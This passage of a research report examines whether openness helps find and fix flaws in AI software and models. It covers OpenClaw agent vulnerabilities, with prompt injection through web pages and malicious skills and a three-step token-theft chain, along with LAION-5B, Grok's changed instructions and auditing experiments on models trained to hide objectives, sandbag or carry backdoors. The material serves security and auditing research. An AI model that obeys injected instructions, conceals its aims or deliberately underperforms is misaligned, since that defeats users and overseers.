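| Bulk reports to outside maintainers | Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 24% |
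| Bulk reports to outside maintainers | Anthropic, after review by a firm | 1,871 | 25% |
| Bulk reports to outside maintainers | Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 5% |
| Bulk reports to outside maintainers | XBOW | 1,060 | 12% |

Maintainers had fixed 629 of the 5,087 reports in Anthropic's two rows, or about one in eight. Some of the reports may have been too recent to have been dealt with. The programs also looked at different software and found flaws of different severity, so how they sent the reports can't explain the whole gap. Still, the low share for syzbot, an automated Linux tester that predates AI bug-finding, suggests that maintainers were struggling with bulk reports before AI increased their number.

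Companies judged 72 percent of XBOW's 886 closed reports to be genuine, but they had fixed only 130 of the 1,060 flaws it reported.

When Anderson argues that openness helps attackers and defenders equally, he assumes that somebody fixes each bug as soon as it is found. If maintainers fix a quarter of the bugs reported to them, an attacker who runs a similar search can still find the rest. Openness could then favor attackers even if it speeds up both sides' searches equally, because attackers can use a flaw without waiting for anyone's approval.

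AI can write fixes too. Maintainers accepted 69 percent of the patches from one program, and Google's agent CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by October 2025. In OpenAI's Defense Factory, a service for partner organizations, users later withdrew only 0.53 percent of the fixes. But few developers of these systems publish how many of their patches turn out to work, and a maintainer still has to decide whether to trust a stranger's change. Human programmers also write faulty fixes. In one study that Lbath and colleagues cite, about 7 percent of 4,080 security fixes did not completely remove the vulnerability. Lbath and colleagues recommend that finders send only confirmed flaws, each with a proposed fix, and that funders prioritize review and patches over more discoveries.

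### Fixes, attacks and waiting users

The median time from report to fix hardly changed for the privately reported cases in the sample, staying between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. These cases came from the Zero Day Initiative, which gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw. Chrome became somewhat faster, with its median falling from 50 days in 2020–2023 to between 36 and 45 in 2026. For flaws credited to an AI finder, it took 16 to 26 days.

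The stable median offers limited reassurance because it includes only flaws that vendors eventually fixed, so a backlog of unfixed reports could grow without raising it. In the most recent quarter the median was 148 days, longer than the deadline, but that figure is based on only 28 cases. None of the sampled cases credits an AI system, so they don't directly show how vendors handle flaws that AI finds.

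Attacks hadn't noticeably sped up, judging by the US cybersecurity agency CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. Among vulnerabilities listed within 90 days of their CVE record, the median delay was 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Between 24 and 30 percent were listed by the day the record appeared, with no trend.

The security company Mandiant instead measures the average time from a patch to the first observed attack. It fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to 5 days in 2023, and to an estimated minus 7 days in 2025, meaning that attacks came before the patch on average. Most of that fall happened before AI systems were finding flaws in real software. Lbath and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the calm in CISA's data: defenders may be keeping up with the extra flaws, or attackers may not yet be using AI widely or in ways that the catalogue captures.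 The records aren't enough to establish which explanation is correct.

Open projects are particularly at risk between the publication of a fix and its installation, because attackers can read the change to the source code and work out what was wrong. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only what was public when each came out. In a demonstration by Anthropic, Mythos Preview wrote attacks on browser engines from public patches within hours. Patches usually take far longer to install. One study of companies found that a patch for users' machines could take more than six months to reach 90 percent of them. Verizon reported that organizations had fully dealt with only 26 percent of the vulnerabilities known to be under attack in 2025. Automatic updates help only modestly. In one study, silent updates reached half of the vulnerable machines in 27 days,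 compared with 41 for manual updates.

AI also makes it riskier to keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready. A typical deadline is 90 days, which is safe only if nobody else is likely to find the same flaw in that time. A 2017 estimate suggested that others rediscover only about 5.7 percent of secretly held vulnerabilities in a year. But in October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed secrecy period ended. Linux developers now ask people to treat bugs found with AI as already public. If that becomes normal, defenders will have less time to prepare a fix in private.

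The best evidence on reducing vulnerabilities supports preventing them rather than reviewing code to find them. Google has written more and more of Android, its phone operating system, in programming languages that prevent common memory-handling errors. Those errors fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20 percent in 2025. A closed project can use these languages as easily as an open one.

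### Security advisories for AI software

Most of these records concern browsers and operating systems. For AI software, *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) collected 295 security advisories mentioning language models that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026. The advisories affected 133 packages. The researchers judged that 84 of these packages existed mainly to run or manage language models, and those 84 accounted for 226 of the advisories.

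The flaws were mostly of familiar types. The most common, with 24 cases, was code injection, in which an attacker gets a program to run code of the attacker's choosing. Command injection, which is closely related, and unsafe deserialization had 22 cases each. Deserialization rebuilds a program's internal objects from stored or transmitted data, and it is unsafe if specially made data can make the program do something else. One such flaw was in vLLM, a popular program for running open-weight models. Ordinary programmers know how to find and repair mistakes like these, so experience from other open-source software should carry over best to this part of an AI system.

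Shifat and colleagues found no new type of coding flaw specific to language models, but that finding depends partly on how the advisories classify flaws. The advisories have no field for whether a model was involved, and their labels describe the faulty code but not how an attacker reaches it. The researchers therefore re-sorted 100 advisories by hand, using a list of AI risks from the security organization OWASP. They put 44 under weaknesses in outside components, 20 under giving a model too much power to act, and 18 under prompt injection, in which text manipulates a model into doing something it shouldn't. They placed 37 of the advisories under more than one heading.

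In one case, an attacker's text influenced what a model passed to a connected tool. The program didn't check the model's output, and the tool ran it as a command. A programmer can fix the code that runs commands, but the model will remain just as easy to manipulate, and the next tool someone connects to it may have the same vulnerability.

Advisories may also miss faults in the models themselves. None of the 100 advisories concerned models presenting false information as fact, a well-known problem with language models. Shifat and colleagues suggest that this may reflect what people report and which advisories the study sampled, rather than an absence of the risk. A developer who publishes weights can therefore have no security advisories even though the model has serious faults.

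About 80 percent of the advisories listed a fix when the researchers collected them, whereas most of the language-model projects that Liu and colleagues examined showed no sign of a security fix. The two results are compatible because a project that publishes advisories already has somebody attending to security. Earlier research on Python packages, which Shifat and colleagues cite, found that more than half of vulnerabilities were still unfixed when they became public.

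Attackers can also use public registries to distribute their own software. In Python's public registry, researchers have found thousands of malicious packages that relied on tricks such as names closely resembling those of genuine packages. Review of the genuine package doesn't protect someone who installs a malicious one by mistake.

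## Cases of public scrutiny: OpenClaw, LAION-5B and Grok's instructions

OpenClaw, a hobbyist project, is an AI agent that runs on its owner's computer and takes requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. A language model decides how to carry them out, and it can run commands, change files, browse the web and send messages. Shifat and colleagues found 295 security advisories that mentioned language models over about a year. In the following eleven weeks, OpenClaw alone received 470.

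The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger published the program in November 2025 as a weekend project called Clawdbot. It got modest attention until he relaunched it as OpenClaw on January 29, 2026, then passed 200,000 GitHub stars within weeks. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,800 people had contributed by late April. But in its first months of fame, the project had no steering committee, no security response team and no requirement to review add-ons before publication.

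### OpenClaw's 602 advisories

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts the 470 advisories from January 31 to April 15. The first 73 came from a coordinated audit that ended on February 16. Another 150 arrived by the end of February, while developers were still merging fixes for the first batch, and 247 more by April 15. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts 602 by May 15.

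That is about 4 advisories a day in the first wave, 12 in the second, 5 in the third and 4 in the month after it. The rise in the second half of February and the later fall probably reflect changes in how closely people were looking for flaws more than changes in how dangerous OpenClaw was. The code had been public since November, yet the first advisory dates from two days after the relaunch. The December version presumably had plenty of flaws too, but hardly anyone was looking for them.

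The security company AISLE complained that millions of people were running OpenClaw and very few were auditing it. AISLE's AI system had found 15 of the first 73 flaws, more than any other source. The company sells this kind of work, so it has a reason to stress the shortage of auditors, but the dates support its complaint. The project also got better at handling reports during the spring, which would have raised the count of flaws even if the code had stayed the same.

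But Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, counted 2,151 changes to the main code in December and 16,832 in May. New code brings new flaws, so a steady rate of advisories can't show whether the old flaws were running out.

Attention doesn't explain everything, either. More searching brings flaws to light sooner, but they were already in the program. Zhang and colleagues recovered the vulnerable code for 446 advisories, 146 of them rated high or critical in severity. Suwansathit and colleagues' count shows that the flaws were spread across most of the program.

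| Part of OpenClaw | What it does | Advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Connects the other parts and checks who may use them | 121 |
| Messaging channels | Receive messages from 15 platforms and check the sender | 119 |
| Command filter | Decides which commands the agent may run | 77 |
| Tools | Carry out the model's requests, such as opening a file or web page | 69 |
| Container | Is meant to confine the agent to a sealed-off part of the computer | 39 |
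| Plugins and skills | Add abilities written by other people | 28 |
| Model's context | Holds all the text the model reads | 11 |
| Other | Operating system, model provider, messages between agents | 6 |

Zhang and colleagues describe most of these as ordinary software faults that become serious because the agent has so much power over its owner's computer. Standard tools still missed most of them. On 217 of the later advisories, one popular code scanner flagged 21.7 percent and another flagged 13.8 percent. Together they flagged 31.3 percent, even though the test counted a warning anywhere in the right file as a success.

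Zhang and colleagues then wrote new scanning rules based on OpenClaw's earlier flaws, which raised the two scores to 66.8 and 75.1 percent. When they ran the improved scanners on the current code and checked 50 warnings by hand, only 6 were real. So a maintainer could not have cleaned up OpenClaw with an off-the-shelf scan. The project needed reviewers who understood how agents fail, and those reviewers came only after it became famous.

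### Why the patches left the design weakness in place

An OpenClaw owner can list the people who may give the agent orders. On the chat service Nextcloud Talk, OpenClaw accepted either a person's permanent ID or their display name, which users can change. If the list included "alice", a stranger could change their display name to "alice" and give the agent orders. The Telegram code had the same flaw with usernames. One of the project's own tests checked that a listed username was accepted, and it passed, so the developers had treated this as correct behavior.

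Suwansathit and colleagues found 13 advisories of this kind across messaging platforms. Each platform's code had its own identity check, so a fix for Telegram did not protect Nextcloud Talk. They think one shared check, audited once, would have prevented all 13.

Small flaws in different parts could also combine into a large one. Suwansathit and colleagues reconstructed an attack with three steps:

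1. The attacker gets the agent to connect to a false gateway, and the agent sends its access token there.
2. The attacker uses the token to log in to the real gateway.
3. The gateway lets the attacker change the list of approved commands, after which the agent will run whatever the attacker likes.

Developers patched every link in this chain. But the links existed because each part of OpenClaw trusted input from the parts around it, and no single part enforced the rules for all of them. Someone reviewing only the gateway might find its behavior reasonable, given its assumption that anyone allowed to run commands could also approve them. Patching the gateway fixes that assumption in one place, but a similar assumption elsewhere can complete another attack chain.

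The command filter had a related problem, because it evaluated commands by their text. The same command can be written in many ways, so any list of forbidden spellings would be incomplete. Between February 22 and 24, the developers patched three separate ways of disguising a forbidden command.

Even a perfect filter would not stop an attacker who gets the model to misuse a permitted command. MITRE (2026), a nonprofit that does research for the US government, investigated four early OpenClaw cases. In one, researchers made a web page containing hidden instructions. When the agent read the page, it ran a script that planted further instructions in its future prompts, which let the attacker keep sending it orders. The model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's web page as one stream of text, which patching the gateway cannot change.

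In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits finished an audit of OpenClaw as part of Patch the Planet, OpenAI's program for securing open-source software. OpenAI had hired Steinberger in February. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), which summarizes the project's own announcement, reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities. None was critical, two were high-severity, and the developers had fixed all those they could act on. This is a better result than the spring's, although the auditors may have examined different things. Some of the vulnerabilities were familiar, such as permissions lost when a request passed through several steps.

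### Repairs and exposed installations

The best-documented repair fixed a flaw that let an attacker take over an agent as soon as its owner clicked a link. According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, the developers patched it shortly before its public disclosure on February 3. The fix was in the version released on January 29, but Techzine reported that most of the installations visible online were running older versions. Someone had found and reported the flaw, and the developers had fixed it promptly, but users were not protected until they installed the new version.

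Nobody has published a reliable overall repair rate. Zhang and colleagues couldn't trace the fix for 130 of the 602 advisories, though some of those may have been fixed. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) checked 358 issues labeled as security-related on OpenClaw's GitHub page and kept 180 that described a concrete problem. Of these, 137 (76 percent) were closed and 43 were open. Maintainers also close issues that they reject or can't reproduce, so the share they fixed is probably lower.

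Some of the danger came from how owners set up the program. By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026), by the internet-scanning company Censys, found 21,639 installations open to the public internet on January 31. A few days earlier, in another of MITRE's cases, a researcher had come across hundreds of open control pages that let the researcher read the passwords for connected services and get the agent to run commands.

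Two months later the number was higher. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) gives Censys's figure for March 31 as 63,070, well below a February peak, and attributes part of the fall to public warnings. That is plausible, though some owners may have lost interest. The January and March figures may also come from different ways of recognizing an installation, and an exposed installation isn't necessarily exploitable.

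Reviewers can't correct an owner's settings, but developers can choose safer defaults. In August 2026 OpenClaw 2.0 added a sandbox, a sealed-off space for running untrusted code. The sandbox was off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register. Like a patch that owners have to install, it could protect only those who found it and turned it on.

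### Malicious skills

People share OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, through a public registry called ClawHub. A skill consists mainly of written instructions for the agent. A malicious skill doesn't need to exploit a fault in the code, because the agent is built to follow those instructions. In the terms used for models, the resulting harm is use harm.

One skill was advertised as a way to fetch financial data from Yahoo. Its instructions required the owner to install a helper program first. The agent passed this requirement on with its usual authority, but the program was malware. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that the skill itself contained nothing executable, so a registry that scanned its files for malicious code would have found none.

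*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that publishing a skill required only one instruction file and an account more than a week old. By February 5, investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts. These skills stole passwords, cryptocurrency and the keys to online services.

Other tallies differ widely, partly because the registry was growing and partly because investigators counted different things. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) cites two counts by the security company Koi. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) counts only cases its researchers confirmed by hand, and they didn't have time to check everything their scanner flagged. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) combines a scan of the whole registry with test runs and manual review, so its figure is the most useful for judging how common malicious skills were.

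| Malicious skills | Basis of the count | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 341 of 2,857 | Koi's first audit of ClawHub | *ClawHub Security Signals* |
| 824 | Koi's later update | *ClawHub Security Signals* |
| 1,184 | Skills traced to twelve accounts by February 5 | *Towards Secure Agent Skills* |
| 76 | Cases confirmed by hand in an old copy of ClawHub | *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* |
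| 627 of 66,157 | Confirmed cases in a copy of ClawHub from April 20 | *From Instructions to Exploits* |

Bad skills made up 12 percent of those examined in Koi's first count and just under 1 percent in the April count. The registry grew more than twentyfold between the two counts, so a fairly constant number of bad skills could explain most of the drop.

All the skills on ClawHub were public, but users showed few signs of reviewing them. Xiong and Zhang found that the number of skills grew from 33,399 in March to 65,175 in June, when 77.86 percent had neither a star nor a comment. These figures may understate the scrutiny, since some users may have read a skill carefully and said nothing. But readers who found a problem mostly left no warning for others, and about 85 percent of the readable skills appeared to involve sensitive abilities, such as running commands or using the network.

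A skill's popularity is a poor substitute for review. In one of MITRE's cases, researchers exploited weaknesses in the registry to make a poisoned skill look trustworthy, and the skill recorded more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.

ClawHub also displayed results from three automated scanners, which differed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had assessed. Xiong and Zhang had two people with security experience judge 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The best scanner flagged about 61 percent of the skills that the reviewers thought needed a closer look, and the worst flagged about 22 percent. The reviewers were concerned about roughly a quarter of the skills that no scanner had flagged. These percentages apply to a pool of 276 skills that the researchers could match exactly to archived files, and a skill that worries a reviewer isn't necessarily malicious.

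*MalSkills* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the scanners miss attacks. It reports 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries, including ClawHub, that already ran security checks.

Removal went better than detection. Of the 627 malicious skills confirmed in the April copy of ClawHub, only 23 were still identifiable there on July 15. Two publishers had posted 88 percent of the 627, and all of their skills were gone. A registry can remove skills effectively because users come to one place for them. But deleting a skill from ClawHub doesn't recover any passwords it has already stolen, and *From Instructions to Exploits* doesn't establish how many people had installed these skills before they were removed.

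ClawHub became harder to study during the boom. A public archive of the skill files went offline after March, and the registry stopped showing the text of comments. Xiong and Zhang could continue their research only because they had saved copies.

### LAION-5B

Reviewers could read OpenClaw's code and propose a repair, but nobody could read through the nearly six billion entries in LAION-5B, a dataset for training image generators. The German nonprofit LAION published the dataset in March 2022 as a list of links to images on the web, each with a caption. Developers downloaded the images from the original sites, and the early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on parts of the collection.

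Abeba Birhane and two other outside researchers had already reported, in October 2021, that a smaller predecessor, LAION-400M, contained pornography, images of rape and racist stereotypes. Google had used LAION-400M to train its image generator Imagen, and in 2022 it gave the harmful content as one reason for not releasing the model. Despite the 2021 findings, LAION published the larger dataset, adding a score for how likely each image was to be unsafe.

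In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained 3,226 entries suspected of linking to child sexual abuse material. Outside organizations had confirmed about 1,000 of them. Researchers can't lawfully collect such images, so Thiel used LAION's safety scores to pick out likely entries. He checked those with PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. He then searched the dataset for pictures similar to the matches, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped verify the results.

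The suspected entries made up about one in 1.8 million, so a random sample of 10,000 would have had roughly a 0.6 percent chance of including even one. Thiel needed the complete list, and the safety scores LAION published with it helped him narrow the search.

LAION took the dataset offline when the report came out. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection groups and from Thiel. Many of those links probably no longer worked. LAION also removed links to private photographs of children that had been reported by Human Rights Watch, which found 170 pictures of Brazilian children after reviewing less than 0.0001 percent of the dataset.

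So public review worked, but slowly. LAION-5B had been available for 21 months before Thiel's report, and the cleaned version came out eight months after it. The cleaning was also bound to be incomplete, since matching against lists can remove only images that somebody has already identified.

The last step mostly failed, because LAION could ask people to clean or replace their copies of the old dataset but couldn't make them do it. Models already trained on the images were even harder to correct. Thiel recommended that developers stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless they had added safeguards. The company Runway removed its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, eight months after the report, but other people posted their own copies.

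It is unclear how much the illegal images changed these models. Thiel thought they probably had some influence, but a model trained on adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children can combine the two. Removing the illegal images would therefore not have prevented misuse of image models, although training on records of real abuse is wrong in itself.

If the dataset had been closed, only its owner could have run Thiel's check, though fingerprint matching would have worked just as well. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon had found hundreds of thousands of suspected abuse images in data it gathered for AI training and had removed them before training. But child-safety officials said that Amazon hadn't told them where the images came from, which made the reports hard for police to use. When a company cleans its data without publishing it, outsiders have to trust that it did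 so.

An independent auditor with private access would avoid much of that problem. Private access would also avoid one risk of publication, since a public list of links with safety scores could help offenders find illegal images as well as help researchers remove them. But no such auditor had examined LAION-5B, and it is hard to see who would have paid for one.

### Grok's instructions

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and one version of it answers posts on the social network X. On May 14, 2025, it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about unrelated subjects. xAI said somebody had changed Grok's system instructions without authorization. The company promised to publish the instructions on GitHub so the public could examine every change. It also promised to stop employees from changing them without review and to set up a team to monitor Grok's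 answers around the clock.

Outsiders could sometimes read the instructions before that. In February 2025, users got Grok to reveal an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder confirmed the instruction and blamed an employee. Asking a chatbot for its instructions is unreliable, though, since it may refuse or make something up. The GitHub page gave outsiders an official text and a history of changes.

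On July 6, xAI added instructions for Grok to assume that the media were biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The Verge reported both changes the next day. On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted many of the posts, temporarily stopped Grok's written replies and removed the line about politically incorrect claims from the published instructions.

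Here the early steps of the review chain worked quickly. People reading the published instructions noticed a worrying change before the worst posts appeared. But the public could review a change only after it was live, and nothing obliged xAI to wait for comments or answer them. Readers also can't predict very well how a sentence will affect a model, and a defender of the new line could have pointed out that it called for evidence.

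On July 12 xAI gave a different explanation. It said a change to other software had added obsolete instructions to the ones Grok was using, and that these stayed active for 16 hours. The instructions were to match the tone of the post Grok was answering and not to worry about offending people who were politically correct. xAI said this led Grok to echo extremist users. The company said it had identified the lines responsible through repeated tests.

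If xAI's account is right, the published text didn't explain the incident, because the GitHub page contained the instructions but not the software that assembled them. The line everyone could see looked like the cause but may have contributed little. If the account is wrong, outsiders can't easily prove it, because they can't rerun the system as it was on July 8. Publication did help a little, by showing when xAI added and removed a line that was at least relevant.

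xAI went on updating the page, but the page didn't cover everything. Grok 4 came out on July 9, and the programmer Simon Willison noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. He got the model to print its instructions, and they didn't mention Musk. xAI explained that the model had inferred that it should agree with the company, and on July 15 it changed the instructions and posted the new text. In August, 404 Media reported that Grok's website was exposing the instructions for several of its characters, including a "crazy conspiracist". People found those in the website, not through xAI's promise to publish. Nor could any outsider confirm that the text on GitHub was exactly what Grok was running at a given moment.

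### The limits of selected cases

All three cases are famous because somebody found something wrong. Similar problems stay unknown when nobody examines a public dataset, or when the owner of a closed one quietly deletes what it finds. Open projects would therefore look worse than they are relative to closed ones if we counted known scandals, and better if we counted successful discoveries.

Cases like these can disprove sweeping claims. Thiel's audit shows that outsiders can find serious faults that a developer missed. OpenClaw's outdated installations show that a published fix doesn't protect everyone, and Grok's July posts show that visible instructions don't guarantee that a chatbot will behave acceptably.

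These cases can't establish how often public review works. xAI published Grok's previously private instructions, which allows a before-and-after comparison, but two known incidents in the months before and at least one soon after are far too few to estimate an effect. xAI also promised internal reviews and closer monitoring at the same time, so even a long period without incidents would have been hard to attribute to publication. To isolate the effect of access, researchers would have to give some reviewers the code or weights, withhold them from others, and compare what each group finds.

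## Experiments on whether access helps reviewers find faults

Researchers can measure the effect of access by planting a fault in a model. Because they know what the fault is, they can count how often reviewers with different tools find it.

### The hidden-objective audit

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Samuel Marks and colleagues had four teams investigate a language model with a secret aim. Reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training and so teach it how to answer, can have mistaken preferences. The language model's secret aim was to exploit those preferences, whether or not that helped the user.

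*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the aim got into the model. Marks and colleagues first trained it on invented documents describing 52 of these preferences, such as a liking for needless decimal places or film recommendations. They then trained it to exploit all but a few of them. A model that exploits those few too has learned the general aim, not just a list of habits. One preference was against answers admitting that flaws in training might affect a chatbot, so a model pursuing the aim would also hide that it was doing so.

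*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the aim. Marks and colleagues also tested indirect ways of getting the model to reveal the preferences. The results revealed something about them 1.2 percent of the time when the model wrote the user's next message instead of its own, and 11.4 percent of the time when it continued a text about "the assistant".

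Four teams are too few to show which kind of access helped, and people can't repeat the contest once they know the answer, but AI agents can. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internals found the aim 13 percent of the time. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 percent. Anthropic reports that the data search and the internal tools were both key to winning. But it had used the same contest to improve its agents, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

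The pooled result is also a rough test of Linus's law. If each agent had an independent 13 percent chance of success, at least one of four agents would succeed about 43 percent of the time (1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 0.43). Pooling many agents did no better than that. Anthropic noticed that its agents fixated on early guesses, and agents that fixate on the same wrong guess add little to each other's work. Pooling also required picking out the right answer from the wrong ones.

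To replicate the experiment, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B and published it. After they trained it to resist questioning, it almost never revealed its aim, and the tricks that had sometimes worked on the original failed too. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal signals into separate features. One feature became active when the model exploited a preference, but it also responded to chemistry terms. They ran no contest to test whether this feature would lead an auditor to the aim.

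### Searching the training data

Reviewers can learn more from a model's training data than from its answers. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 to be secretly loyal to one politician. If a user seemed to hold extreme views that would benefit the politician, the models encouraged violence or sabotage. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. The loyalty showed in about 70 percent of the test conversations meant to trigger it, and almost never in similar conversations about other politicians.

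Lamerton and Roger tried five ways of questioning the models, with 30 answers for each combination of model, method and level of prior knowledge. Auditors found nothing when they knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty, or when they also knew what kind of conversation triggered it. Once they knew which politician to ask about, the best success rate was 17 percent.

For comparison, an AI monitor read 100 random conversations from the training data and rated how worrying each one was. When 12.5 percent of the data was planted, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were planted. When about 3 percent was planted, one of the three with the highest rating was. These numbers are small, but the monitor didn't have to know about the politician, and a single planted conversation would be enough to start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger didn't test tools for examining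 the model's internals, so their study compares access to the training data only with questioning the model.

The two can also work together. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model and want to catch those who do it for harmful ends. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that an agent with the customer's data and the fine-tuned model caught about half of the harmful jobs, with false alarms on 1 percent of harmless ones. The agent used the data to decide what to ask the model. The company already has both, so it can run this check without publishing either.

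An outsider can do the same only if the developer publishes the data, which most open-weight developers don't. A dishonest developer could remove the incriminating part before publishing. Lamerton and Roger cite research showing that training data can pass on a trait even when each example looks innocent, so a monitor reading the examples would miss it.

### Reading weights and running the model

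A reviewer who has a model's weights can inspect the numbers and run the model freely. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) compared these two abilities. The experiment used Gemma 3 270M, a small open-weight model, fine-tuned to write code. Some versions had a backdoor that made the code they wrote send its web traffic to a different address if the request contained a secret phrase.

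In the first method, a script compared the weights before and after fine-tuning and wrote a one-page summary of the words the change affected most. An AI reviewer read the summary and a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the backdoor correctly each time. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models.

The second method ran both versions on six ordinary tasks and listed the words that fine-tuning had made more likely. With that list, the same reviewer caught 46 of the 47. The method didn't need the secret phrase, because the backdoor slightly changed the model's probabilities even without it. The difference between 40 and 46 could be due to chance, but the methods differed far more on LoRA adapters, small add-on files that many people use to share a fine-tuned model. With adapters, the reviewer caught 41 of 48 from the outputs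 and none from the weights.

These results depend heavily on the type of fault. Bulut designed the weight summary around this backdoor, and when a backdoor changed only one character of the address, the reviewer missed all 12 cases. The experiment also didn't include an attacker who knew about the method. *Weight Oracles* (2026) trained a language model to read weights, and the model detected kinds of backdoor it hadn't seen before. Across a varied set, it rated a randomly chosen backdoored network as more suspicious than a clean one 81 percent of the time, but those networks had only about 2,000 weights each.

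Two studies of medical prediction models also found little benefit from seeing the weights. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) had the AI model GPT-6 Astra look for planted relationships in networks trained on simulated patients. Without a calculator, it could reliably read only the small networks. With a calculator, it found the relationship in all 27 runs where it could see the weights and in all 12 where it could only ask for predictions.

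In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) repeated the test on models trained on records of real stroke patients. GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs using only the models' predictions. Access to the weights added little on the two networks where they tried it.

Such models are unusually easy to examine from outside. The stroke models had 25 inputs, such as age and blood pressure, so an auditor can vary each one and see how the prediction changes. A language model accepts any text, so an auditor could question it for years without finding a secret phrase.

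### When internal tools got in the way

AuditBench tests a wider range of faults in language models. Its main set has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or quietly favoring Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models not to admit these behaviors, then had an AI agent investigate each model 16 times with different tools. In each run, the agent could make ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

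The agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0 percent with the best tool, which gave the model pieces of plain text to continue outside the usual chat format. The tool didn't look inside the model. A second AI wrote a varied set of these texts. When the agent had to write its own, the tool didn't help, and in two thirds of those runs the agent never used it.

Tools that examined or altered the model's internals gave mixed results. They helped on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training in concealment. On models with the stronger kind, the agent did slightly worse with internal tools than with chat alone. With one tool, which altered the model's internal signals to make it more honest, the agent's success rate fell to 22.3 percent. The altered models often confessed to faults they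 didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

Internal evidence could still be decisive in particular cases. On one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed it toward questions about regulation. It succeeded in 14 runs with another internal tool, but in 15 with each of two of the outside tools.

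The table compares outside and internal access where researchers tested both on the same kind of model.

| Experiment | Fault | Success from outside | Success with internal access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues, AuditBench | Behavior learned from documents, weaker concealment | 40.2% with chat, 86.6% with the best tool | 46.9%, average of five tools |
| Bulut, fully fine-tuned models | Redirected web traffic | 46 of 47 | 40 of 47 |
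| Bulut, LoRA adapters | Redirected web traffic | 41 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Liu and Yang, simulated patients, two network sizes | Planted relationship | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

The agent in AuditBench ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a more capable investigator might make better use of noisy internal evidence.

The UK AI Security Institute ran a blind contest on the harder problem of detecting models that deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that the auditors misjudged most of the models, including harmless ones that their opponents had designed to look suspicious. Tools that read the models' internal signals did better than questioning but raised false alarms. Further training worked best, and a single correct example was enough to restore the hidden abilities. Because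 this training sometimes improved harmless models too, it was more reliable for removing deliberate underperformance than for detecting it.

### Deep access without publication

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, that auditors need more than the ability to question a system. Outside methods did at least as well in every row of the table, but this doesn't refute their argument, because most of those methods need much more than a public chatbot offers. Bulut's comparison requires the model from before fine-tuning and the probability of every possible next word. The best AuditBench tool requires control over the raw text that goes into the model. People who have the weights can do all of this, while customers of a hosted service can do only what the company permits. Further training, the most useful method in the UK contest,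 also requires either the weights or the developer's cooperation.

These experiments therefore support giving reviewers deep access, though they are weaker evidence that the benefit comes from reading the weights themselves. They also show that access to the weights isn't enough when the evidence of a fault is in the training data.

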